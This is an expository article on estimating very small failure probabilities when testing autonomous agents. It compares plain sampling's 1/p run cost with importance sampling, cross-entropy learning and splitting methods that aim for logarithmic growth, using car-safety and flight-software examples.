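# Estimating very small failure probabilities when error must grow only with the logarithm: targets, methods and what they imply for testing reliable autonomous agents

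## Why plain sampling needs about 1/p runs

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics and computer simulation that deals with events so infrequent that an ordinary number of trials will probably contain none. Its older uses are in engineering and finance. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, mention failures of transport systems and nuclear plants, bankruptcies of financial companies and losses of information in telecommunication networks. A newer use is testing autonomous agents, which are systems that choose their own actions over many steps, such as the software that drives a car, the controller that keeps a robot on its feet, or a language model that operates a computer for someone. A tester can estimate a failure rate of one in ten simply by counting failures. But if the agent fails one time in a million,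 the tester can watch a hundred thousand successes in a row and still not know whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

The obvious way to estimate an agent's failure probability, p, is to run it many times and report the fraction of runs that fail. This takes a number of runs proportional to 1/p. Other methods aim for a number that grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/p, which would make otherwise impossible tests of very reliable agents practical. These methods require assumptions that plain sampling doesn't. How useful those assumptions are depends on how many runs plain sampling needs, which we can work out with a short calculation.

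### The agent and its test

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sets out the problem in a form that fits most agents. A run is one execution of the agent, in a simulator or in the world. It starts from conditions x, which the tester can set. The symbol z stands for everything else that affects the run and that the tester neither sets nor sees, including any random choices the agent may make among its actions and the noise in its surroundings. An indicator c(x, z) equals 1 if the run ends with a failure having occurred and 0 otherwise. The tester has to fix in advance what counts as a failure. In the paper's simulated car races, x was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall. In its experiments with a simulated humanoid, x was a standing pose and a failure was a fall, defined as the head dropping below 0.7 metres.

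The operating distribution is the probability distribution over the conditions in which the tester assumes the agent will work. Draw X from it, let the remaining randomness Z fall as it may, and the failure probability is

p = E[c(X, Z)],

the average of the indicator over both. So p belongs to the agent and the operating distribution together. The same driver has one p on a distribution of gentle bends and probably a larger one on hairpins.

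An estimator is a rule for turning the results of runs into a guess at p. The simplest, plain Monte Carlo, draws N conditions independently from the operating distribution, runs the agent once on each, and reports the fraction of runs that failed. The guess varies from one test to the next because it depends on which conditions were drawn. Its variance is the average squared distance between the guess and its mean. For plain Monte Carlo that mean is p, so the estimator is unbiased. Cost is naturally measured in runs, since running the agent (and, in real-world tests, paying someone to supervise it) usually costs far more than the arithmetic afterwards.

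### Why absolute error misleads

Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and p, while relative measures divide by p. In *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues define an estimator's relative variance as its variance divided by the square of the true value, and its relative error as the square root of the relative variance.

One silly estimator is enough to show why absolute error will not do. Suppose p is one in a million, and take the estimator that returns zero whatever the agent does. It needs no runs at all and it is off by one in a million, which in absolute terms is superb. It also contains no information. Its mean-square error is p², and dividing by p² gives a relative mean-square error of exactly 1, or an error of 100%. (Its variance is zero, since its answer never changes, and so its relative variance is zero as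 well. Relative variance is therefore a fair measure only for unbiased estimators. For any other kind, the squared bias has to go in too.)

Relative error matters for decisions because the expected harm from an agent is p multiplied by the harm each failure causes. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so benefit and harm balance at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per mile. An estimate with an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ cannot distinguish a car worth selling from one that does a hundred times as much harm as good.

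Yet the guarantees that machine learning usually relies on concern absolute error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the true mean exceeds the average of N bounded outcomes by more than ε. For outcomes of 0 or 1, keeping that chance below δ takes

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, which comes to about 15,000 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. That is a sensible test for an image classifier with an error rate of a few per cent. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ it is worthless, since always answering zero already beats the promised accuracy by a factor of 10,000. Tightening ε to a tenth of p pushes the requirement to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ runs. Plain sampling does not really need that many, because the inequality makes no use of the fact that a rare event has a small variance. The same looseness affects an example that Uesato and colleagues work in an appendix, where the large cost of a crash stretches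 the range of outcomes by a factor of 10⁸ and the required number of trips, which goes with the square of the range, by 10¹⁶. The direction is right, but the size of the number owes a lot to the inequality.

A looser form of relative accuracy, the factor-of-r criterion, requires the estimate to lie between p/r and pr, for some factor r above 1, with probability at least 1 − δ. Asking only for the right order of magnitude suits quantities that range over many powers of ten, because an estimate can be at most 100% too low but any number of times too high. Uesato and colleagues use r = 3, which at p = 10⁻⁶ allows estimates from about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. An estimate of zero fails for every r. The criterion is coarse but sufficient for many choices. For example, if two agents differ tenfold in failure probability, estimates within a factor of three of the truth still rank them correctly.

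Chebyshev's inequality connects the two standards. An unbiased estimator with relative variance v falls outside the factor-of-r interval with probability at most v/(1 − 1/r)², so a small enough relative variance guarantees the factor criterion. The reverse does not hold, because the criterion doesn't limit how far off the estimate can be when it falls outside the interval.

### The variance of plain Monte Carlo

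Each run contributes an indicator C that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the square of C equals C, so E[C²] = p and the variance of one run is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. Dividing by p² as well gives the relative variance of plain Monte Carlo:

p(1 − p)/N ÷ p² = (1 − p)/(pN).

For small p this is very nearly 1/(pN). The relative error is the square root, about 1/√(pN).

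With a fixed number of runs N, the relative variance of plain sampling grows as 1/p, and the relative error grows as the square root of 1/p. A failure that is a hundred times rarer therefore makes the relative error ten times larger. People sometimes describe the error as inversely proportional to p, which is true only of the relative variance. The two are easy to mix up, partly because authors call the relative variance the "squared relative error", as L'Ecuyer and colleagues do in passing, and some works drop the word "squared". The relative variance determines how many runs a test needs. It is inversely proportional to N, so keeping it fixed as p shrinks requires N to grow as 1/p.

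If p = 10⁻⁶ and the target relative error is 10%, the relative variance must be 0.01, so plain sampling needs N = 100(1 − p)/p, or about 10⁸ runs.

The product pN has a plain meaning. It is the number of failures the tester should expect to see, and the relative error is one over the square root of it. A tester is in effect paying for failures, each of which costs about 1/p runs. Different demands come down to different numbers of failures:

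| What the tester wants | Expected failures, pN | Runs at p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 3 | 3 million |
| An estimate within a factor of 3, with 95% probability | about 5 | about 5 million |
| An estimate within 20%, with 95% probability | 96 | 96 million |
| A relative error of 10% | 100 | 100 million |
| An estimate within 10%, with 95% probability | 384 | 384 million |

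The 20% and 384-failure rows use the normal approximation, in which 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Tuffin and Ridder give a formula that uses Chebyshev's inequality instead. For the last row, it requires about 2,000 expected failures, or two billion runs. The choice of method changes only the constant multiplying 1/p.

The experiments of Uesato and colleagues agree with the second row. Their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. By repeating the whole evaluation many times, they found that plain sampling needed about 510,000 runs, or 4.6 expected failures, before 95% of its estimates were within a factor of three of the truth. The simulated car, which failed more often, needed 11,000 runs. They also observed that accuracy at these small sample sizes does not improve steadily with more runs. This happens because failures come in whole numbers. With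 exactly 3/p runs, a single failure gives an estimate of p/3, just inside the interval, and the estimate falls outside it about 5% of the time. With a few more runs, a single failure gives an estimate slightly below p/3, so the chance of falling outside the interval jumps to about 20%.

When the failure probability is one in a million, plain Monte Carlo with a million runs has a relative mean-square error of almost exactly 1, the same as an estimator that always returns zero. With fewer runs the error is larger. If each test uses 10,000 runs, about 99 tests in 100 have no failures and give an estimate of zero. The remaining test typically has one failure and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. The estimator is unbiased, so the average over many tests is correct, but that doesn't help a tester who does only one. The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem, because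 when every run succeeds the sample variance is zero and the interval around the estimate has no width. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that in rare-event problems the variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

### When no run fails

A test of a reliable agent will therefore usually end without a single failure, and the tester needs something better to report than zero. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

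(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After N runs without a failure, 3/N is therefore an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure probability, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the approximation gives 0.100 and the exact calculation gives 0.095. With 10, they give 0.30 and 0.26.

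The 3 comes from requiring 95% confidence. For 99% it becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. Uesato and colleagues state that being confident the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε runs. This is a minimum, because exactly 1/ε runs without a failure give only 63% confidence.

The same formula also gives the chance of missing a problem altogether. An agent with failure probability p gets through 1/p runs without failing 37% of the time, and through 2/p runs 13.5% of the time. A test as long as the humanoid's training, which took just under 300,000 runs, would still have produced no falls about 6.5% of the time, and most testers use far fewer runs for evaluation than for training. Plain sampling also can't rank agents that never fail during testing. When Uesato and colleagues used it to compare 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different points in its training, 36 never fell.

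The bound means that if p were above 3/N, N runs without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/N. A probability for p requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what the tester believed before the test. With a prior that is uniform between 0 and 1, p has a 95% probability of being below about 3/N after N clean runs. With Jeffreys' prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, that limit is about 1.9/N. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that such supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and argues for putting real knowledge into the prior.

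The same work warns that using the upper bound as a cautious stand-in for p can backfire in later decisions. An agent with 1,000 clean runs gets the figure 0.003, thirty times worse than an agent that failed 100 times in a million runs, only because the first agent has been tested less. Adding bounds together compounds the pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Suppose a tester lists ten kinds of failure and sees none of them in N runs. Ten separate bounds of 3/N add up to 30/N, but because every run was free of all ten kinds, the same data support a bound of 3/N on the total.

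### Stopping after a fixed number of failures

To work out N from the variance formula, a tester needs to know p, which is what the test is meant to estimate. The tester can instead choose a number of failures k in advance, run until the k-th failure, note the run N at which it occurred, and report (k − 1)/(N − 1). This estimate is unbiased for k of at least 2. When failures are rare, its relative variance is about 1/(k − 2) for any k above 2, which doesn't depend on p. A tester who stops at the 102nd failure gets a relative error of about 10% whether the agent fails once in a thousand runs or once in a billion.

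This procedure, however, needs just as many runs. Each failure takes 1/p runs on average, so the whole test takes k/p on average, which is again about 10⁸ for k = 102 and p = 10⁻⁶. The procedure fixes the relative error and lets the number of runs vary, while ordinary plain Monte Carlo does the opposite, but the relation between error and number of runs is the same. It is less convenient in one respect, because if the agent fails much less often than the tester expected, the test will run far longer than planned.

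### Cars and flight software

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 for that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock estimate that Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only about four million miles without one.

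Even 275 million miles is a lower limit, since it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. For an even chance, its fatality rate would have to be about a quarter of the human one, and for a 90% chance, about 28 times lower. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure the rate to within 20%, the fleet must accumulate 96 deaths. That number depends only on the precision wanted, but the distance needed to reach it also depends on the fatality rate. At the human rate, it is 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

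The RAND argument applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence about a car, though one could object that nobody would judge a car by mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the argument on a mailing list for safety engineers as straightforward inference for that case. He notes that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test. A developer who updates the driving software at any point in those 12.5 years therefore can't count the miles already driven as evidence about the new version without a further argument that they still apply.

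Software for aircraft faces a stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the customary requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Its worked example uses 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one.

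One failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the tester wants to tell a system that meets the requirement from one that is ten times worse, and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. A test that stops at the first failure will pass the bad system more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to around 1%, but takes an expected 342 years with ten thousand copies. Even a requirement ten times looser, 10⁻⁹ per hour, calls for 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for one copy.

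In all these calculations the number of runs scales with 1/p, so each tenfold gain in reliability takes ten times as many runs to demonstrate. Running tests faster or in greater numbers helps only by a fixed factor. A simulator that runs a thousand times as many episodes for the same money lets the tester certify a failure probability a thousand times smaller, but a further thousandfold reduction requires episodes to become a thousand times cheaper again. Butler and Finelli found that a flight controller with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years when the tester feeds it an input every tenth of a second. But the tester cannot choose how often a flight controller receives inputs, and slower systems tend to do more work on each one.

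A more ambitious way to avoid 1/p runs is to measure some larger probabilities and multiply them. Engineers of the time proposed having three teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions, which is too rare to measure directly by testing. At one execution a second, the chance of system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same measurements are compatible with anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Checking for independence at such low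 probabilities means waiting for joint failures to appear, which again takes about 1/p runs. Multiplying is still valid if each factor is a conditional probability that someone has measured. Splitting, a method that breaks a rare failure into a chain of likelier steps, multiplies probabilities of this kind, so it doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent.

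## What a logarithmic target means and how many runs it would save

Researchers who study rare events use "logarithmic" for several different goals, and a method can meet one without meeting the others.

The most important goal for a tester is a polylogarithmic number of runs, which means that, at a fixed relative error, the number of runs never exceeds some constant times a power of ln(1/p). This logarithm grows very slowly as p shrinks, from 13.8 when p is one in a million to 20.7 when p is one in a billion. If the number of runs is proportional to the square of the logarithm, the rarer failure takes 2.25 times as many runs, whereas plain sampling would need a thousand times as many.

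Textbooks on simulation usually mean a weaker property, logarithmic efficiency, which compares the logarithm of an estimator's second moment (the average of its squared output) with the logarithm of p. The number of runs a logarithmically efficient method needs may grow faster than any power of ln(1/p), as long as it grows more slowly than every power of 1/p.

"Logarithmic" can also refer to the scale on which a tester measures error. Some work on language models, for example, scores an estimate by how far its logarithm is from ln p. An estimate is within a factor of r of p exactly when its logarithm is within ln r of ln p, so the factor-of-3 criterion allows an error of about 1.1 on this scale. Small errors are nearly the same size on both scales, so overestimating p by 10% gives an error of about 0.1 in ln p. A percentage error in ln p is a much more lenient measure, because a 10% error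 in ln p puts p wrong by a factor of about 4 at one in a million and about 8 at one in a billion. Measuring error on a logarithmic scale doesn't change the number of runs a method needs.

### The formal criteria

Let Y be an estimator's output from one run, with average p. In plain sampling, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In importance sampling, the tester draws conditions from a distribution that makes failures common, and Y for a failed run is the probability of its conditions under the operating distribution divided by their probability under the new one. This weight corrects for the extra failures, so the average is still p.

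Write σ² for the variance of Y. As in plain sampling, averaging N independent runs divides the relative variance σ²/p² by N, so a relative error of e takes

N = (σ²/p²) / e²

runs. Nakayama and Tuffin (2023), in *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts*, give the same rule for confidence intervals. A 95% interval that reaches a fraction w of p to either side takes (1.96/w)² times the relative variance. The number of runs is proportional to the relative variance in either case, so the formal criteria all concern how σ²/p² behaves as p shrinks. L'Ecuyer and colleagues collect the main ones:

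- Vanishing relative error: σ/p tends to 0.
- Bounded relative error: σ/p stays below some fixed limit.
- Logarithmic efficiency: ln E[Y²] / ln p tends to 2.

The 2 in the last line is the best possible value. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so E[Y²] is at least p² and its logarithm is at least 2 ln p. Dividing by ln p, which is negative, gives a ratio of at most 2. For plain sampling, E[Y²] = p, so the ratio is 1. A method whose ratio stays at 1.5 has a relative variance of about 1/√p. At p = 10⁻⁶ it needs a thousandth of the runs of plain sampling, but each tenfold drop in p still multiplies the number it needs by about 3.2.

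If the ratio tends to 2, the relative variance grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p, even (1/p)^0.001. Nakayama and Tuffin express this by requiring σ/p^(1−δ) to tend to 0 for every δ between 0 and 1.

Vanishing relative error implies bounded relative error, which implies logarithmic efficiency. An estimator whose relative variance grows as a power of ln(1/p) is logarithmically efficient, but its relative error is not bounded. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example in which p = exp(−η/ε) for a constant η, and the relative variance is a polynomial in 1/ε. Since 1/ε is ln(1/p) divided by η, the relative variance is also a polynomial in ln(1/p), and it grows without limit as p shrinks. Estimators for queues and financial losses often behave this way because their designers start from large deviations theory, which describes the exponential rate at which probabilities shrink.

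In other settings, meeting the logarithmic target also guarantees bounded relative error. If p and E[Y²] both shrink as powers of the same parameter, the ratio of their logarithms can reach 2 only if the power for E[Y²] is exactly twice the power for p, which keeps the relative error bounded. This happens in standard models of machines with very reliable components.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues give examples of vanishing relative error. It requires the sampling distribution to approach an ideal one, the operating distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from the ideal distribution fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give p. But a tester would need to know p already to compute the weight.

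All these criteria concern a sequence of problems in which failure becomes rarer, but a tester has one agent with one p. The tester could usually extend that case into a sequence in more than one way, such as by making the definition of failure stricter or by imagining ever more reliable versions of the agent. A method may do well in one sequence and badly in another. In *Some Asymptotic Regimes for Quantile Estimation*, Nakayama and Tuffin (2024) find that the relative error of quantile estimates can vanish, stay bounded or grow indefinitely, depending on the method and on which limit they take.

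### How the number of runs grows

The table shows the number of runs needed to reach a fixed relative error under several growth laws. The last two columns assume a relative error of 10% and a constant of 1 in front of each law, though a real method's constant may differ.

| Relative variance of one run | Growth in runs, p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | Growth in runs, p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | Runs at p = 10⁻⁶ | Runs at p = 10⁻⁹ |
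|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p (plain sampling) | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 million | 100 billion |
| ln(1/p) squared | 1.36 times | 2.25 times | 19,100 | 42,900 |
| ln(1/p) | 1.17 times | 1.5 times | 1,380 | 2,070 |
| Constant (bounded relative error) | none | none | 100 | 100 |
| exp(√ln(1/p)) | 1.35 times | 2.3 times | 4,100 | 9,500 |
| (1/p)^0.1 | 1.26 times | 2.0 times | 400 | 790 |

The logarithmic rows are easy to check by hand. When p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the magnitude of its logarithm in any base grows by a factor of 7/6, or 1.17, and the square of that is 1.36. Each further tenfold drop in p requires a smaller proportional increase in runs. From 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, the squared logarithm grows by a factor of only 1.23.

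A claim that a method's error "grows logarithmically" could mean that either the relative error or the relative variance of one run is proportional to ln(1/p). The number of runs needed is proportional to the relative variance, so it grows with the square of ln(1/p) in the first case and with ln(1/p) in the second. The two readings differ by a factor of about 14 when the failure probability is one in a million and about 21 when it is one in a billion, so a reader has to find the formula before working out a budget.

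Whether a squared-logarithm method saves runs also depends on its constant. At p = 10⁻³ the squared logarithm is 48, compared with 1,000 for 1/p, so a method with a constant above 21 needs more runs than plain sampling. This break-even constant rises to about 5,000 at 10⁻⁶ and about 2.3 million at 10⁻⁹. The method therefore saves runs for very reliable agents, but it may save none for an agent that fails once in a thousand runs.

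The last two rows of the table show that a method's asymptotic class does not determine how many runs it needs in practice either. The function exp(√ln(1/p)) eventually outgrows every power of the logarithm, so a method with this relative variance is logarithmically efficient but does not have polylogarithmic cost. Yet at p = 10⁻⁹ the function is about 95, while the squared logarithm is 429. With equal constants, the squared logarithm is smaller only when p is below about 10⁻³². The law in the last row is not even logarithmically efficient, since its ratio of logarithms is 1.9. It is still better than the other two at any failure probability a tester could care about, since the strictest requirements for aircraft software are around 10⁻⁹ and the squared logarithm becomes smaller only near 10⁻³⁹.

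So a proof that computation grows only polylogarithmically in 1/p assures a tester that it won't grow rapidly as failures become rarer, but it doesn't show which of two methods needs less computation for a given agent. To compare them, the tester needs each method's actual relative variance at the relevant p and the total computation each estimate takes.

### Counting all the runs

Bounded relative error is trivial to achieve if cost doesn't count. Take plain sampling, define one "output" of the estimator as the average of 1/p runs, and its relative variance is about 1 for every p. L'Ecuyer and colleagues use a similar example to motivate work-normalised criteria, which include the cost of producing an output. If t is the expected cost of one output Y, the work-normalised versions are:

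- Bounded relative error: t × E[Y²]/p² stays below a fixed limit.
- Logarithmic efficiency: ln(t × E[Y²]) / ln p tends to 2.

A simpler measure for agents is the relative variance of the final estimate multiplied by the number of runs used. For plain sampling, this product is (1 − p)/p regardless of the number of runs, so averaging more runs doesn't make the method look more efficient. Dividing the product by the square of the target relative error gives the number of runs needed.

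If t grows as a power of ln(1/p), a method keeps its logarithmic efficiency after the correction, since ln t is negligible beside ln p, but it loses bounded relative error, because even slow growth in t eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The correction can also help a method. L'Ecuyer and colleagues cite a case in which the relative second moment grows as 1/ε while the computation per output shrinks in proportion to ε, so their product stays bounded.

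The average computing time per output can be misleading when that time is random, because an estimator may usually finish quickly but sometimes run for an enormously long time. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that if the higher moments of the computing time are unbounded, the chance of completing even one output within a fixed time limit may go to zero as failures get rarer. A tester with a deadline therefore has to look at the distribution of computing times as well as the average.

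### When the estimated variance can't be trusted

The criteria so far concern the estimator's true variance, which a tester doesn't know. To put an error bar on an estimate, the tester uses the sample variance from the same runs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that this sample variance can be unreliable even when the estimator has bounded relative error.

A made-up estimator shows how the sample variance can mislead. Suppose each output is 1,000 times p with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise a fixed value very slightly below p, so that the average is exactly p. The relative variance is about 1, and nearly all of it comes from the rare large outputs. With 1,000 runs, the tester has a 99.9% chance of never seeing one. The sample variance is then zero, and the tester reports an estimate with no apparent error. In the other 0.1% of tests, a large output appears and roughly doubles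 the estimate. Now suppose the large output is A times p and has probability 1/A², where A grows as p shrinks. The relative variance stays at about 1, so the estimator has bounded relative error, but the sample variance becomes less and less reliable.

The error in the sample variance depends on the fourth moment of Y. If κ is the average of (Y − p)⁴ divided by σ⁴, the sample variance from a large number N of runs has a relative variance of about (κ − 1)/N. In the example κ is about a million, so estimating the variance to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, compared with about 100 runs to estimate p to within 10%.

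L'Ecuyer and colleagues therefore extend the criteria to higher moments. The relative moment of order k is

E[Yᵏ] / pᵏ,

and an estimator has a bounded relative moment of order k if this stays below a fixed limit as p shrinks. For k = 2 the condition is the same as bounded relative error. Higher orders are stricter, and each implies all the lower ones. If σ shrinks in proportion to p, a bounded moment of order 4 guarantees that the sample variance has bounded relative error too. Logarithmic efficiency extends in the same way: for order k, ln E[Yᵏ] / (k ln p) must tend to 1.

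The problem also occurs in simple realistic models. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a machine with two types of component and two components of each type, which fails when both components of one type are down. Its failure probability p is about ε⁶, where ε is small. Under their importance sampling scheme, one route to failure is sampled with probability ε¹² and gives an output of about ε⁻⁴ times p. This route adds ε⁴ to the relative variance, which vanishes as ε shrinks, but ε⁻⁴ to the relative fourth moment, which grows without limit. The estimator therefore has vanishing relative error, the strongest of the three basic criteria, but fails the fourth-moment condition. Sampling the first step of that route with probability ε⁸ instead of ε¹² keeps the relative moments of every order bounded.

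Error bars usually also rely on the normal approximation, whose accuracy depends on the third moment. The Berry–Esseen inequality bounds the approximation's error by a constant times E|Y − p|³ / (σ³√N). The bounded normal approximation criterion requires E|Y − p|³/σ³ to stay below a fixed limit, so that a given number of runs makes the approximation equally good for every p. In the made-up example this ratio is about 1,000, so the bound is useful only when N is well over a million.

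Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. Researchers often report the factor by which a new method reduces the variance, and they calculate it from sample variances. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that this comparison may take a huge number of runs even when every method has bounded relative error. A method will look better than it is if its runs happen to miss its rare large outputs.

### When the variance is too strict

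Relative variance can also make an estimator look worse than it is. The made-up estimator has a relative variance of 1, but in 99.9% of tests with 1,000 runs, its estimate is within about 0.1% of the truth, much closer than that variance suggests. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that judging estimators by variance can mean rejecting some that work well in practice. Their work is motivated partly by autonomous vehicles and assistive robots, where failures may occur in many separate regions of a high-dimensional space of conditions.

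The most likely failure in each such region is called a dominating point. The usual advice for importance sampling is to find all the dominating points and sample around each one, because leaving out even an unimportant one can greatly increase the variance. In high dimensions, finding them all may be impossible.

An example with a single normal variable shows how extreme the effect can be. The condition X has a standard normal distribution, and the agent fails if X is above 4.75 or below −9.51. The upper region has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the lower one about 10⁻²¹, so leaving out the lower region changes p by about one part in 10¹⁵. If we instead sample X from a normal distribution centred at 4.75, half the runs fail, and if none of them lands in the lower region, the relative variance is about 5.4. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 runs, compared with 100 million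 for plain sampling.

The true relative variance, however, is about 6.5 × 10¹⁵. A draw lands in the lower region with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but its weight would exceed 10²⁴, and the variance depends on squared weights, so these draws dominate it. By the variance formula, the method needs 6.5 × 10¹⁷ runs, billions of times as many as plain sampling. Yet the chance that any of the 540 runs will land in the lower region is about 10⁻⁴³.

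Bai and colleagues trace the problem to Chebyshev's inequality (they name the closely related Markov inequality), which shows that a small relative variance is sufficient for an accurate estimate, but not that it is necessary. They therefore propose a criterion on the error itself, called probabilistic efficiency. With high probability, the estimate must differ from p by no more than a chosen fraction of p, using a number of runs that does not grow exponentially as the event becomes rarer. The limit on runs is essential, because with enough of them the huge weights would eventually appear.

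Under standard assumptions from large deviations theory, sampling around only the most significant dominating point is provably enough for probabilistic efficiency. If several points tie as the most significant, the tester needs to sample around all of them, but can leave out the less significant ones.

This result helps only a tester who has found the most significant point. If the lower region in the example began at −4.5 instead, it would have a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times that of the upper region. The same 540 runs would almost certainly miss it, and their results would look just as reassuring. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the variance criteria, which they consider safer whenever a tester can find all the dominating points.

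Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, make a related argument by following the error as the number of runs increases. This is a preprint, and arXiv marks a later version as withdrawn, so its general theorems deserve caution. They consider problems in which p shrinks exponentially with a parameter n, let the number of runs grow as exp(rn), and define logarithmic relative accuracy as the limit of

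−(1/n) ln |p̂/p − 1|,

where p̂ is the estimate. It gives the exponential rate at which the relative error shrinks. They report that this equals r/2 for every positive r, which is the usual error of one over the square root of the number of runs, exactly when the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

For other estimators, the improvement can stall, as one can check in the normal example without their theorem. The relative error falls in the usual way until it reaches about 10⁻¹⁵, the share of p in the lower region. It then stays there until the tester has made roughly 10⁴⁵ runs, enough to start seeing that region. Nobody needs to estimate a failure probability to fifteen digits, so the stall is harmless here. Choi and Glynn conclude that which of two estimators is better depends on the accuracy wanted and the number of runs available, not on variance alone.

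### Methods that learn where to sample

Many methods learn a sampling distribution from a first batch of runs and then use it to estimate p. The learned distribution depends on chance, so the relative error of the final estimator is also random. Tuffin and Ridder adapt the criterion of bounded relative error to this situation.

Their example uses the cross-entropy method, which picks from a family of distributions the one closest to the ideal distribution over failures. The task is to estimate the probability that an exponential variable with an average of 1 falls below 0.01, which is 0.00995. The method makes 1,000 ordinary draws, of which about ten fall below 0.01, and uses those ten to choose a new exponential distribution. Tuffin and Ridder repeated the procedure 100 times. The variance of the resulting estimator ranged from 5.34 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.52 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to relative variances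 of 0.54 and 4.6. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about 100, so even the worst of these results was a large improvement. But an unlucky tester would need about 8.5 times as many runs as a lucky one. (Tuffin and Ridder give this ratio as 12, which doesn't match the two variances.)

They propose three probabilistic versions of bounded relative error:

- In the weak version, for any confidence level below 100% there is a limit K such that, at each level of rarity, the learned estimator has a relative error below K with at least that confidence.
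- In the strong version, a single limit holds with that confidence across all levels of rarity at once.
- In the version in expectation, the relative variance, averaged over the randomness of the learning, stays bounded.

The version in expectation is the most useful for planning a test, because Chebyshev's inequality directly gives a fixed number of final runs that is enough for every p. Unlike Bai and colleagues, Tuffin and Ridder measure quality by variance and allow for bad luck only in the learning.

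None of the three versions counts the runs used for learning. In the exponential example, the quality of the new distribution depends on how many draws fall below the threshold, and those draws come from ordinary sampling. Keeping about ten of them as the threshold shrinks takes about 10/p draws in total. The final stage can therefore have bounded relative error while the whole procedure still needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p. Tuffin and Ridder acknowledge this omission and say that a truly robust algorithm would also keep the effort of the first stage bounded.

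## Splitting a rare failure into a chain of likelier steps

Methods that learn where to sample usually need some failures to learn from, and waiting for those failures can take about 1/p ordinary runs. Splitting avoids the wait by using runs that came close to failing. It relies on a severity score, a continuous number S that measures how close a run came to failure. For a car, this could be the smallest gap to another vehicle during the run, with the sign reversed so that higher scores are more dangerous. The agent fails when S reaches a threshold, and the tester works up to that threshold through a series of lower levels s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. A run that reaches one level has also reached every lower one, so

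p = P(S ≥ s₁) × P(S ≥ s₂ | S ≥ s₁) × P(S ≥ s₃ | S ≥ s₂) × …,

where the last factor is the probability of failure given the level just below it. Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and a tester can measure a probability of 0.1 to within 10% with only 900 runs.

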